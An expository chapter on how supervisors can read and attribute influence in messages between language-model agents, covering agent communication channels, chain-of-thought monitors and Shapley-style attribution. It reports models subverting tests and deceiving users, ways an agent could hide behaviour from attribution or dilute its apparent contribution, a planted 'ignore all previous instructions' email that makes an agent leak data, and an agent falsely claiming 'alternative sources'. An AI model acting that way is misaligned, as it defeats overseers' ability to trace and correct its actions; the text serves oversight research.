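# Monitoring and interpreting natural-language communication between language-model agents

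## Agents that talk to each other, and who supervises them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, calls the software around the model the harness. The harness builds each prompt, interprets each answer, calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and keeps the loop going without a person steering every step. Instructions from the owner, web pages, program output and notes from other agents all reach the model in the same input, which is one reason it is hard to tell afterwards which of them led the model to act as it did.

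Agents increasingly work in groups. Sometimes a single developer splits a job among several agents because one agent doing all of it would run into conflicts between prompts, context and objectives, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*. In other groups, each agent represents a different person. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent worked from a short interview with its owner and could not consult the owner once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents negotiated in everyday language, with no fixed protocol.

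The supervisor is the person, team or organisation that must answer for what such a group of agents does. The agents' messages are the obvious evidence for the supervisor to examine. A message is any text that one agent writes and another can read, whether the first sends it to the second or leaves it where the second will find it.

### How agents pass information to each other

Some agents send each other direct messages. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a lead agent can start several teammates, each with a mailbox file on the user's disk. An agent sends a message by writing an entry into the recipient's file. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for this still experimental feature, the user can open any teammate's record and write to that teammate directly. The software deletes the mailbox folder when the session ends, so a supervisor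 who arrives later has to rely on whatever other records survive.

According to the same documentation, a teammate that starts in planning mode sends the lead a request to approve its plan, and the software approves the request on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. Someone who reads only the mailboxes would see a request followed by an approval and could easily assume that the lead had reviewed the plan.

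In a handoff, one agent stops and another takes over. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents presents the handoff to the model as a tool. For example, a triage agent in a customer-service app can call a tool that transfers the customer to a refund agent, and can include a short note giving the reason. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the refund agent receives the entire conversation so far by default, but the developer can add a filter that changes what it receives. The refund agent may therefore read something different from what the customer saw, so a supervisor needs a record of the filtered conversation to know what the agent read.

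How much the first agent should pass on is an open design question. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares five strategies, including passing the full output with its reasoning, only the conclusion, a brief free-form summary, or just the finished piece of work, such as a plan or a critique. Passing everything proved redundant. Brief summaries did well in some runs with small models (8 billion parameters) but fell behind simpler strategies with larger ones. The paper's explanation is that a short message can still lack what the next agent needs. Developers still have good cost reasons to shorten messages, but a supervisor who can read only the messages won't see what was cut.

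Agents can also communicate without addressing anyone. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which every agent reads from and writes to one public board and has no direct contact with the others. A control unit picks who acts next based on the task, the board's current contents and the agents' abilities. One agent looks for contradictions on the board, and another looks after the quality of its contents. The agents have no separate memories, since the board already holds every message. A supervisor can therefore read the whole exchange in one place. However, the log only shows what each agent could have read, not which entries, if any, it used.

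*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from private memories and direct messages, which led to redundancy and fragmented context, to shared boards, documents and databases. These shared stores brought new problems, including clutter, agents competing to write to them, and a lack of rules about which agent may see or change what.

Shared files are the loosest form of communication. An agent edits a document or leaves a comment in code, and another agent finds it later. Such text counts as a message, but a workspace change that isn't a message can steer another agent just as well. For example, when a Claude Code teammate marks a task as complete, the software unblocks the tasks that depended on it, and another teammate may pick one up without receiving a message. Qi and colleagues use the term "implicit communication" for agents inferring each other's intentions from such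 changes. They judge that explicit messages still dominate in language-model systems, and the first reason they give is transparency.

### From numeric codes to sentences

That transparency is fairly new. Before language models were good enough to serve as agents, researchers trained small neural networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which networks learn mainly from rewards for success, and let them invent their own signals. In a typical experiment, a sender sees two pictures, one marked as the target, and sends a symbol to a receiver. The receiver sees the same pictures without the mark and has to use the symbol to pick the target. Both get a reward if it picks correctly. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and any meaning they acquire comes from repeated play.

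The resulting codes could be very hard to interpret. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), describes a system whose word for pizza was 5261 2250 5211. Analysts decoded it. The first number stood for food, the second for baked food and the third for pizzas. Other codes had no such order. Two agents that had learned to signal about photographs of some 500 kinds of object did nearly as well when experimenters showed them blobs of random noise instead. Their symbols therefore cannot have been names for objects such as dogs and cars, and probably conveyed some comparison of shallow visual properties. Lazaridou and Baroni compare decoding to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, since there is no guarantee that anything known about human communication applies.

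Some agents sent each other lists of real numbers instead of symbols, which in effect gives each network access to the other's internal state. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) notes that agents that communicate successfully often still use a protocol that people, or agents trained separately, cannot understand. Better designs partly solved this problem. In the experiments of *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), people who worked alongside agents still had to learn the agents' vocabulary, but they learned it faster and better under one design than under a baseline with arbitrary symbols.

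Language models removed the decoding step. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, a review of factory control systems, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) count it as a practical benefit of natural language that a human supervisor can read the agents' exchanges directly. This benefit could be lost, because putting everything into words takes time and some developers would rather skip it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls communicating in words a bottleneck and surveys methods for passing internal numbers directly between models.

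### Words, interpretation and effect

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are arranging delivery of a table. The seller's agent writes that Thursday works if the van is back from the garage. The buyer's agent tells its owner that the table is coming on Thursday and blocks out the afternoon in her calendar.

The message from the seller's agent shows that the offer had a condition attached, but not how the buyer's agent understood it. The buyer's agent may have lost track of the condition, or noticed it and assumed it would be met, and the calendar entry would look the same either way. The message also doesn't show whether it changed what the buyer's agent did. If the owner had told her agent at the outset that Thursday was her only free day, the agent might have blocked out Thursday whatever the seller's agent wrote. To find out, somebody would have to test what the buyer's agent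 does when the message is missing or different. Attribution methods turn this comparison into a score.

Researchers studying invented codes had already found the same gap. Lazaridou and Baroni report a distinction between positive signalling, where a sender's signals carry information about what it has seen or is about to do, and positive listening, where a signal affects what the receiver does. A sender can do very well on the first while the receiver ignores its signals. Switching to English makes positive signalling much easier to check but does little to make positive listening easier to check.

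In Anthropic's market, the choice of model affected prices without participants noticing. In two of the four parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic found the disadvantage by comparing prices across runs. Owners could not have found it by reading a single negotiation, because it didn't include the price the other model would have got.

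Readable messages between agents may be incomplete, there may be too many for anyone to read, and they may not be what caused the receiving agent to act as it did. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt praise natural language but also caution that being able to read a message does not show that it faithfully explains the action.

### What a supervisor can hold

Agents write so much that people seldom read it all unaided. They use a monitor, a program that reads agents' output and flags or scores it, and is often a language model. OpenAI ran one over its own internal coding agents for five months. The trade outlet IT Brief Australia reported that it covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many set off by staff who were testing it on purpose. No alerts reached the highest severity. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported separately,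 which is encouraging, although nobody can count the cases that both missed.

How much a monitor or a person can find out depends on what they can read. A supervisor with only the messages can check what each side promised, in what order, and whether the promises fit the instructions. The buyer in the example has only the messages from the seller's agent, and a company that hosts a marketplace for other people's agents has only the messages those agents exchange. Such a supervisor can see an agent's reasons only where the agent stated them to its counterpart, and a negotiating agent has an incentive to withhold some of them.

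A transcript records what one agent read, reasoned, wrote and did during a run. The reasoning is called the chain of thought. The model produces this text before it answers or acts, and other agents normally do not see it. With a full transcript, the buyer could check whether her agent's reasoning mentioned the van. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a language model that read other models' reasoning and detected when they subverted tests in coding tasks or deceived users. It could do this because the models had reasoned about the misbehavior in plain words.

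OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this advantage more broadly, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Monitorability means how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a particular hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, but monitorability was very low on one test of reasoning about sycophancy. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything sketchy. The reasoning behind the reply helped the monitor more than the reply alone, and OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in what they tell the user. I expect the same is true of what agents tell each other, but these evaluations tested individual models, not groups.

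Many supervisors never get the raw chain of thought, because companies that rent their models from a developer receive only what the developer chooses to return. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its hosted models, states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* sets out a similar policy, with optional summaries. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass along the unedited reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. For a business whose agents run on hosted models, a "full" transcript usually contains the inputs, messages and tool calls, but at most a summary of the reasoning.

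Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. Reading them requires control of the machine that runs the model, so in practice only developers and people who run open-weight models themselves can do this. A supervisor can use activations to investigate things the agent never put into words, such as whether the seller's agent was processing the van's return as unlikely when it offered Thursday. The drawback is that the supervisor is again decoding numbers, much as researchers did with the invented codes.

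Access also tends to stop at the boundary between owners. The buyer's side and the seller's side may each have a transcript of their own agent, but the messages about Thursday are the only part that both can see.

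## What it means for a message to drive a decision

A message influences a decision to the extent that the agent acts differently with the message than without it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can act differently on the same conversation. The comparison therefore has to be between the probability of each action with the message and its probability without it.

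Let N be the set of n messages that an agent has read, and let v(S) be the probability that it makes a particular decision when it reads its instructions and only the messages in S. *AttriBoT* (2024) and *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) use essentially this set-up for any text in a language model's input, from single sentences to whole documents. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the probability of a given output directly. With a hosted model that returns only text, the supervisor has to rerun the agent many times and count how often it makes the decision. For an agent that cancels nine times in ten, a rate estimated from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.03, so a gap of a few percentage points between two versions of a conversation may be due to chance.

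### The cancelled order

Suppose a purchasing agent has to decide whether to cancel an order for a machine part, and it has three messages from other agents. A and B are both reports that the part fails above 60 degrees, and C reads "the site runs at 70 degrees". The agent cancels with probability 0.9 if it has C and at least one of A and B, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

| Messages the agent has | Probability that it cancels |
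|---|---|
| None, A alone, B alone, C alone, or A and B | 0.1 |
| A and C, B and C, or all three | 0.9 |

The simplest way to score a message is to take it out and keep everything else. This gives the leave-one-out score:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Without A, the agent still has B and C and still cancels with probability 0.9, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Without C, the probability drops to 0.1, so C scores 0.8. A supervisor who followed up only the messages with a positive score would check the thermometer and ignore the failure reports. But removing A and B together also lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, which reverses the decision. If both reports repeat an error from the same data sheet, the cancellation was a mistake, and the supervisor could not use the leave-one-out scores to trace it to its source.

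Leave-one-out misses the reports because it removes only one message at a time, and when either report is removed, the other is still enough to drive the decision. Wang and colleagues give a case where this would help an attacker. A model answers a question about a television release date after reading a genuine announcement and a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either text changes little because the other is enough to produce the answer, so the planted text can score near zero.

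Testing each message by itself fails in the opposite way. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can infer that Alice is taller than Charlie from "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together, but not from either one alone. In the cancelled order, each message alone leaves the probability at 0.1, so this test detects no influence. Removing messages in pairs would identify A and B, but it would miss them again if a third agent had sent the same report.

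### Averaging over every sequence

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. For messages, imagine adding them to the agent's input one at a time and noting how much each one changes the probability on arrival. A message's Shapley value is its average change over all possible sequences. With three messages there are six:

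| Sequence | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

A now gets credit, because in one sequence it arrives after C and before B and tips the decision. Many sequences put the same set of messages ahead of message i, so the usual formula adds up over sets:

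φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other messages. The fraction is the share of sequences in which exactly the messages in S come before message i.

This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the whole effect, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Symmetry requires two messages that make the same difference in every situation to get the same score, as A and B do. The dummy axiom requires a message that never makes a difference to score zero. Additivity requires that if a supervisor adds the probability of cancelling to the probability of requesting a refund, a message's score for the total equals the sum of its scores for the two probabilities. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance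 measures* that if any one of symmetry, dummy and additivity is dropped, other ways of dividing the credit also satisfy the remaining axioms.

The drawback is cost. Exact Shapley values need v for every subset of the messages.

| Method | Values of v needed for n messages | n = 3 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley from m random sequences | about m × n | not worth sampling | about 2,000 for m = 100 |

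Each of these values takes one model call if the supervisor can read the probability off the model, and perhaps a hundred if the supervisor has to rerun the agent and count. Even leave-one-out takes so much compute on long inputs that *AttriBoT* is devoted to approximating it with less. Sampling random sequences makes Shapley values feasible, but Wang and colleagues found that a small sample gave mediocre results and a large one was very slow on long inputs. Their own method first scores whole groups of texts, discards the weaker groups and splits the rest. It also averages only the largest changes a text makes, for example the top 20%, on the grounds that most sequences reveal little. In the example of the cancelled order, keeping only the largest of the six changes would give A, B and C 0.8 each. Such scores flag every message that could have tipped the decision, but they shouldn't be read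 as shares because they no longer add up to a meaningful total.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the reruns. A language model reads one finished transcript and works out which content each part of the answer depended on, and the Shapley values follow by algebra. For the cancelled order, "C and either A or B" becomes AC + BC − ABC, where each letter is 1 if the message is present and 0 if not. Splitting each term equally among its letters gives C a share of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and two thirds of 0.8 is the 0.533 from before. Jiang and colleagues score agents, not individual messages. On 50 medical questions that three agents answered together, their ranking of the agents correlated at 0.81 with the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out, and their method used a quarter as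 many calls. Its weak point is the model's reading of the transcript. One recurring error was failing to notice that either of two routes would have led to the same result, which is how A and B are related.

Likelihood-gain methods use the same comparison, with and without the message. They score a message by how much it raises the probability of what the agent actually wrote.

### Shuffling the records

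Permutation importance needs no reruns of the agent, but it works on a collection of past decisions, not on a single one. The supervisor trains a predictive model f on the records, one row per past order, with columns for what the messages contained. Then the supervisor shuffles one column, so that each order gets the entry from some other order, and measures how much worse f predicts:

PI(j) = accuracy of f on the records − accuracy of f after shuffling column j

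Suppose A, B and C each appeared in half of the past orders, independently of one another. The best possible f predicts a cancellation exactly when C and at least one of the two reports, A and B, are present, and it is right 90% of the time. Shuffling C lowers the accuracy to 60%, so C scores 0.3. Shuffling A or B lowers it to 80%, so each scores 0.1. The reports get nonzero scores here because the records include orders with only one report. Computing the scores requires training f and then running it over the records once for each column and each repeat of the shuffle. The scores describe f, and they apply to the agent only as far as f has learned what the agent does.

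### Signalling and listening

Positive signalling means that a message reflects what its sender saw or did, while positive listening means that it changes what the receiver does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that most measures then used for invented codes captured only positive signalling.

To show why this matters, the researchers had pairs of agents play a simple game. Each round had a new random table of payoffs, and both agents could send a symbol before choosing an action. The symbols predicted the senders' own actions, which looks like two agents announcing their plans. The researchers then trained agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The receivers could learn nothing from these messages, yet the symbols the senders had originally chosen predicted their actions about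 as well. In the smallest version of the game, the measure of this match was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 without.

Each agent's messages correlated with its actions as a by-product of training, because a single network produced both. With separate networks for each, the match fell to 0.028. When the researchers varied the message, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages also gave the receiver little information that it could not have worked out from the payoffs. A supervisor who sees an agent write "I will cancel" and then cancel learns that the agent's words match its own actions, but not whether any other agent took the message into account.

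Messages can also drive decisions without any correlation appearing in the records. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always announces its action truthfully and a receiver that always picks the best reply. Because the payoffs change each round, the best reply to a given announcement is one action half the time and the other action the other half. Over many rounds, the receiver's actions appear unrelated to the messages, although it uses every one of them. Researchers can detect this influence by holding the situation fixed and changing only the message.

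Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this remedy into a formula. For a message m, a situation s and the receiver's possible actions a:

influence = D[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ], where p(a | s) = Σ p(a | m′, s) p(m′ | s)

The second expression averages the receiver's behaviour over all the messages m′ that the sender might have sent, weighted by how likely each was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. In the example of the cancelled order, suppose A and B are present and C had an even chance of arriving. The agent cancels with probability 0.9 given C and with probability 0.5 on average, so the influence of C is 0.37 in natural-log units. The influence of A, with B and C present, is zero. Like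 leave-one-out, the formula holds everything else in place, so it also misses the influence of duplicated messages.

Influence was also rare in Jaques and colleagues' games. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so a supervisor who sampled messages at random would mostly find ones that changed little. The receivers that others influenced most also earned the most, which Jaques and colleagues take as evidence that the messages carried useful information. They caution that their agents met repeatedly, so the others would have learned to ignore an agent that lied. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that meet only once, to trade a table, would not have that reason to be honest.

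An agent can score zero even if it read and considered the message. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) widens positive listening to include a receiver that processes a message and then rejects it. For example, a purchasing agent might check a failure report, find that it concerns a different part, and go ahead with the order. To a supervisor, this is very different from the agent never reading the report, but comparing the final decision with and without the report cannot distinguish the two cases.

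### What a deletion leaves behind

Every method so far relies on v(S), the agent's behaviour in conversations that may never have taken place. If B begins "I can confirm the first report", deleting A leaves B referring to nothing. The agent may then hesitate because the conversation looks broken, and the supervisor will mistake the hesitation for the effect of losing A's information. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 that blanking out messages can make a neural network fail even if the messages contained nothing useful, because its training data contained no blanks.

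*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises the same objection to shuffling. Suppose reports A and B always arrive together in the records. Shuffling column A then creates orders with only one of the two reports, and f has to extrapolate because it has never seen such orders. One version of f might rely on A alone, another on B alone, and a third on either. All three are right 90% of the time on the real records, but the importance of A is 0.2 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.1 for the third.

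*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs overlap like this and equally good models use them differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof. A supervisor can give up one of the three properties. Averaging over many models, for example, gives stable scores but leaves A and B tied, which is the right answer here. The problem is less pressing for a supervisor who edits the real agent's input, because there is only one model to explain.

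Unnatural inputs also make deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial cases that a popular attribution method generates. As a result, the method made the models look fair. An agent that can tell an edited conversation from a real one could, in principle, hide its behavior in the same way.

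Defenders of these methods reply that the problem is careless edits, and that better ones are available. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) agrees that unrestricted shuffling is flawed and proposes three replacements, including one that scores an input conditionally on the others. It reports that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. The equivalent for conversations is to replace A with another message that its sender could plausibly have written, instead of deleting it.

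Plausible replacements also cause problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between plausible and implausible ones a catch-22. Replacing a message with something that fits the rest requires a model of how messages go together. And if A nearly always comes with B, A's presence makes B likely, so A gets credit for B's effect even if the agent never uses A. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Breaking the link between A and B shows what the model relies on, while preserving it shows what tends to accompany the outcome in the world. A supervisor who wants to know which message moved this agent should break the link, even though this produces some unnatural conversations.

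### Compared with what?

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts attribution methods by their mathematical choices, including how they define an absent input and which comparison case they use. These choices can greatly change a message's score. A supervisor could delete C, replace it with "the site runs at 40 degrees", or replace it with "the site runs at 75 degrees". If the agent reasons sensibly, the probability of cancelling falls to about 0.1 in the first two cases and stays at 0.9 in the third. C therefore scores about 0.8 or 0, depending on the comparison. Both scores are correct, because the agent needed to know that the site was hotter than 60 degrees but didn't need the exact reading.

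The supervisor must also decide whether to let the rest of the conversation change. Suppose the sender of B wrote its report only because it had read A. If the supervisor deletes A from the purchasing agent's input but leaves B, the probability of cancelling stays the same. If the supervisor deletes A where it first appeared and reruns every agent from there, B may never be written, in which case the probability drops by 0.8. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes this distinction between direct and indirect effects in the Shapley formula, but the user must know which inputs cause which. Rerunning comes closer to what people usually mean by a message's effect, but every later message may then change for reasons unrelated to A. Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns partly because of this instability and the cost.

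Removing an agent and corrupting it can also have different effects. In one workflow that Jiang and colleagues built, several agents did the expert work and a final agent merged and formatted it. The final agent had a very low contribution score because it added no content, but when the researchers corrupted it, the quality of the group's answer collapsed. A low contribution score therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent unmonitored when sabotage is a concern.

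Attribution is still not arbitrary. Each score is a correct answer to a specific question, as long as whoever reports it also states what they removed, what they replaced it with, and whether they let the later messages change.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is a poor explanation even when it is calculated correctly. One reason is that it is an average of many comparisons and may not match any of them. For example, A's score is 0.133, but adding A raises the probability of cancelling by either 0.8 or 0, depending on what else the agent has.

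The scores also depend on how the input is divided. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a variable to a dataset changes the other variables' scores, even though the model's predictions stay the same. In the cancelled order, if one agent had sent both reports in a single message, there would be two messages, each useless without the other, and each would score 0.4. C's score would fall from 0.533 to 0.4 only because the reports were combined. Duplicating a report raises C's score instead. With k copies of the failure report, C scores 0.8 × k/(k + 1) and each copy scores 0.8 / (k(k + 1)). Nine copies score less than 0.01 each and 0.08 in total, so an agent could make its contribution look negligible by having others repeat it. A supervisor can counter this by grouping messages with the same content before scoring them, but a person or model then has to judge which messages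 say the same thing.

Another objection is that dividing the credit among all three messages conflicts with how people prefer to explain events. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings in certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which is not. In the case of the cancelled order, C corresponds to the temperature, and A and B to the mutations. A fair response is that supervisors do not always want the most natural explanation. Someone looking for the source of a bad decision wants to know that the failure reports played a part, and leave-one-out omits them because it identifies only the necessary message.

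Kumar and colleagues are also unconvinced by the axioms. They quote a game theory textbook's remark that additivity is "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and show that if a model multiplies together independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same score, whatever its value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, because they can give zero to a relevant input and a positive score to an irrelevant one. It suggests that these errors come from counting combinations of inputs that should be excluded.

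Kumar and colleagues discuss a reply by Frye and others that accepts part of this but drops the combinations that make no sense. It averages only over sequences in which causes come before their effects, so if B merely repeated A, all of their joint credit goes to A. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on what the user assumes about causes. This matters less for conversations than for most data, because timestamps at least rule out a later message as the cause of an earlier one.

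### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) gives the most general result against attribution, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete (the efficiency axiom again) if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline of other inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley-based scores have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a model's rates of change along a path from a baseline to the input.

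Consider a user who wants to learn how the model behaves near the present case, for instance whether its output would rise or fall if one input went up a little. The user sees only the attribution score and has to choose between the two possibilities. The theorem states that, for any rule the user adopts:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates, over all models, at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two possibilities. No rule based on such scores can guarantee better performance than a coin toss.

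The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness forces the score to equal the output at this point minus the average output. The function can have any shape near the point and still receive any score, because changing the function far away changes the average. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the function is at its peak, so any change to x lowers it, yet the score is 2, which might tempt someone to increase x further.

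The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around the present case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain curves that take any chosen shape nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition.

The theorem does not directly apply to deleting messages, because whether a message is present is not a continuous variable. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which would include the wording of a message. A supervisor cannot use C's score of 0.533 to predict what the agent would do at 62 degrees. A similar failure occurs even when messages are only deleted. A second agent could start at a probability of 0.1 and simply add 0.133 for A, 0.133 for B and 0.533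 for C. Its Shapley values would be identical to the original agent's, so a supervisor could not use them to tell the two agents apart. But without the two reports, the second agent would still cancel with probability 0.63, while the original agent would drop to 0.1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory does not rule this out, and they tested it. They trained networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used attribution scores to judge which way an output would move and whether an input mattered locally. Shapley-based scores and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on the images. Wang and colleagues, however,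 found 89% of the malicious texts that one type of attack had planted among a model's sources. These results are compatible because finding a text that pushed a model into a specific answer is a different task from predicting how the model would respond to a small change, and success at one is no evidence about the other.

Another response is to blame the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to give similar attributions. If so, a supervisor who distrusts one such method gains little by switching to another. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends axioms more modestly, as facts that can be proved about a method whatever the model or data. That is true, but a provable property is useful only if it is relevant to what the supervisor wants to know.

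Some methods remain valid despite the theorems. Attribution works for linear models, a model's rate of change correctly describes its response to a sufficiently tiny change, and direct testing still works. Leave-one-out is incomplete, since two interchangeable messages both score zero, but its score is only meant to show the result of one particular deletion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model as often as it takes to answer it. In their example, checking whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to catch over 90% of the cases, with no false alarms. A supervisor who already suspects the two failure reports can test them with far less computation by removing both and running the agent again.

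## Tracing one agent's decision back through its conversation

The purchasing agent had only three messages to read. A working agent may take dozens of steps, reading instructions, searching its memory, calling tools and writing notes to itself, and any of that text can lead to its final action. Several research groups have tried to find the responsible text in the transcripts of single agents.

Their usual point of comparison is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for ordinary question answering. It splits a model's input into sentences, deletes random subsets of them, and records how probable the original answer remains each time. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, used as its attribution score, and predicts the log-odds of the answer by adding up the weights of the sentences that are present. The fitting pushes most weights to zero,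 since an answer usually depends on a handful of sentences, and this keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have needed 99.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that caused a model's statement from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the input supports its answer, but the misread sentence still caused it. Their method, ContextCite, is designed to find the text that caused a statement, while the citations that models write usually point to text that supports it.

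Adding up a weight for each message predicts the agent's decision poorly when one message can substitute for another. In the cancelled order, a linear model fitted to all eight combinations of messages gives C three times the weight of A or B. It predicts that the agent would still cancel with probability 0.5 if both failure reports were removed, but the true probability is 0.1.

### Replaying the transcript one step at a time

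ContextCite ignores the order of the text. Agentic attribution, which Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, introduced in January 2026, makes use of it. They cut the transcript into components, each of which is one observation or one action, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a reasoning step or a tool result. The model then rereads the transcript from the start, one component at a time. After each one, the researchers compute how probable the model now finds the action that the agent eventually took:

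gain(i) = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Components with a large gain go through to a second stage, which scores their sentences in two ways. "Context" here means the transcript up to the end of the component:

drop(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context)

The final score is the sum of the two. The full-context term cancels, leaving log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | context without s). A sentence therefore ranks high if the action is likely given that sentence alone but unlikely given the rest of the context.

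If the messages in the cancelled-order example arrive as A, B, C, the gains are 0, 0 and 2.2. If they arrive as C, A, B, report A gets the 2.2 instead. A message's gain is its contribution in the sequence that actually happened, which is one of the six that the Shapley value averages. Calculating gains takes little compute and avoids the gaps that deletions leave, because every prefix is a conversation the agent really had, but a repeated report gets no credit the second time. The sentence score also handles combinations poorly. If the three messages are treated as sentences of one component, C scores 0 and each report scores −2.2, because no message is enough by itself.

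Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight transcripts. They wrote seven of the cases themselves and took one from GAIA, a public set of questions for AI assistants. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both as the agent and for the scoring. The agent behaved well in half the cases and did something undesirable, without triggering any error, in the other half.

In one of the undesirable cases, a financial adviser instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported buying an expensive laptop against the agent's advice. The top sentence said that the laptop had helped the user earn $800. In another case, an email assistant leaks private data, and the method picked out the planted email sentence that told the agent to ignore all previous instructions. A third agent fails to find a report, says it has found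 "alternative sources", and writes a training manual anyway. The largest gain came from the user's request, which had described the report's findings, so the attribution contradicted the agent's account of its sources.

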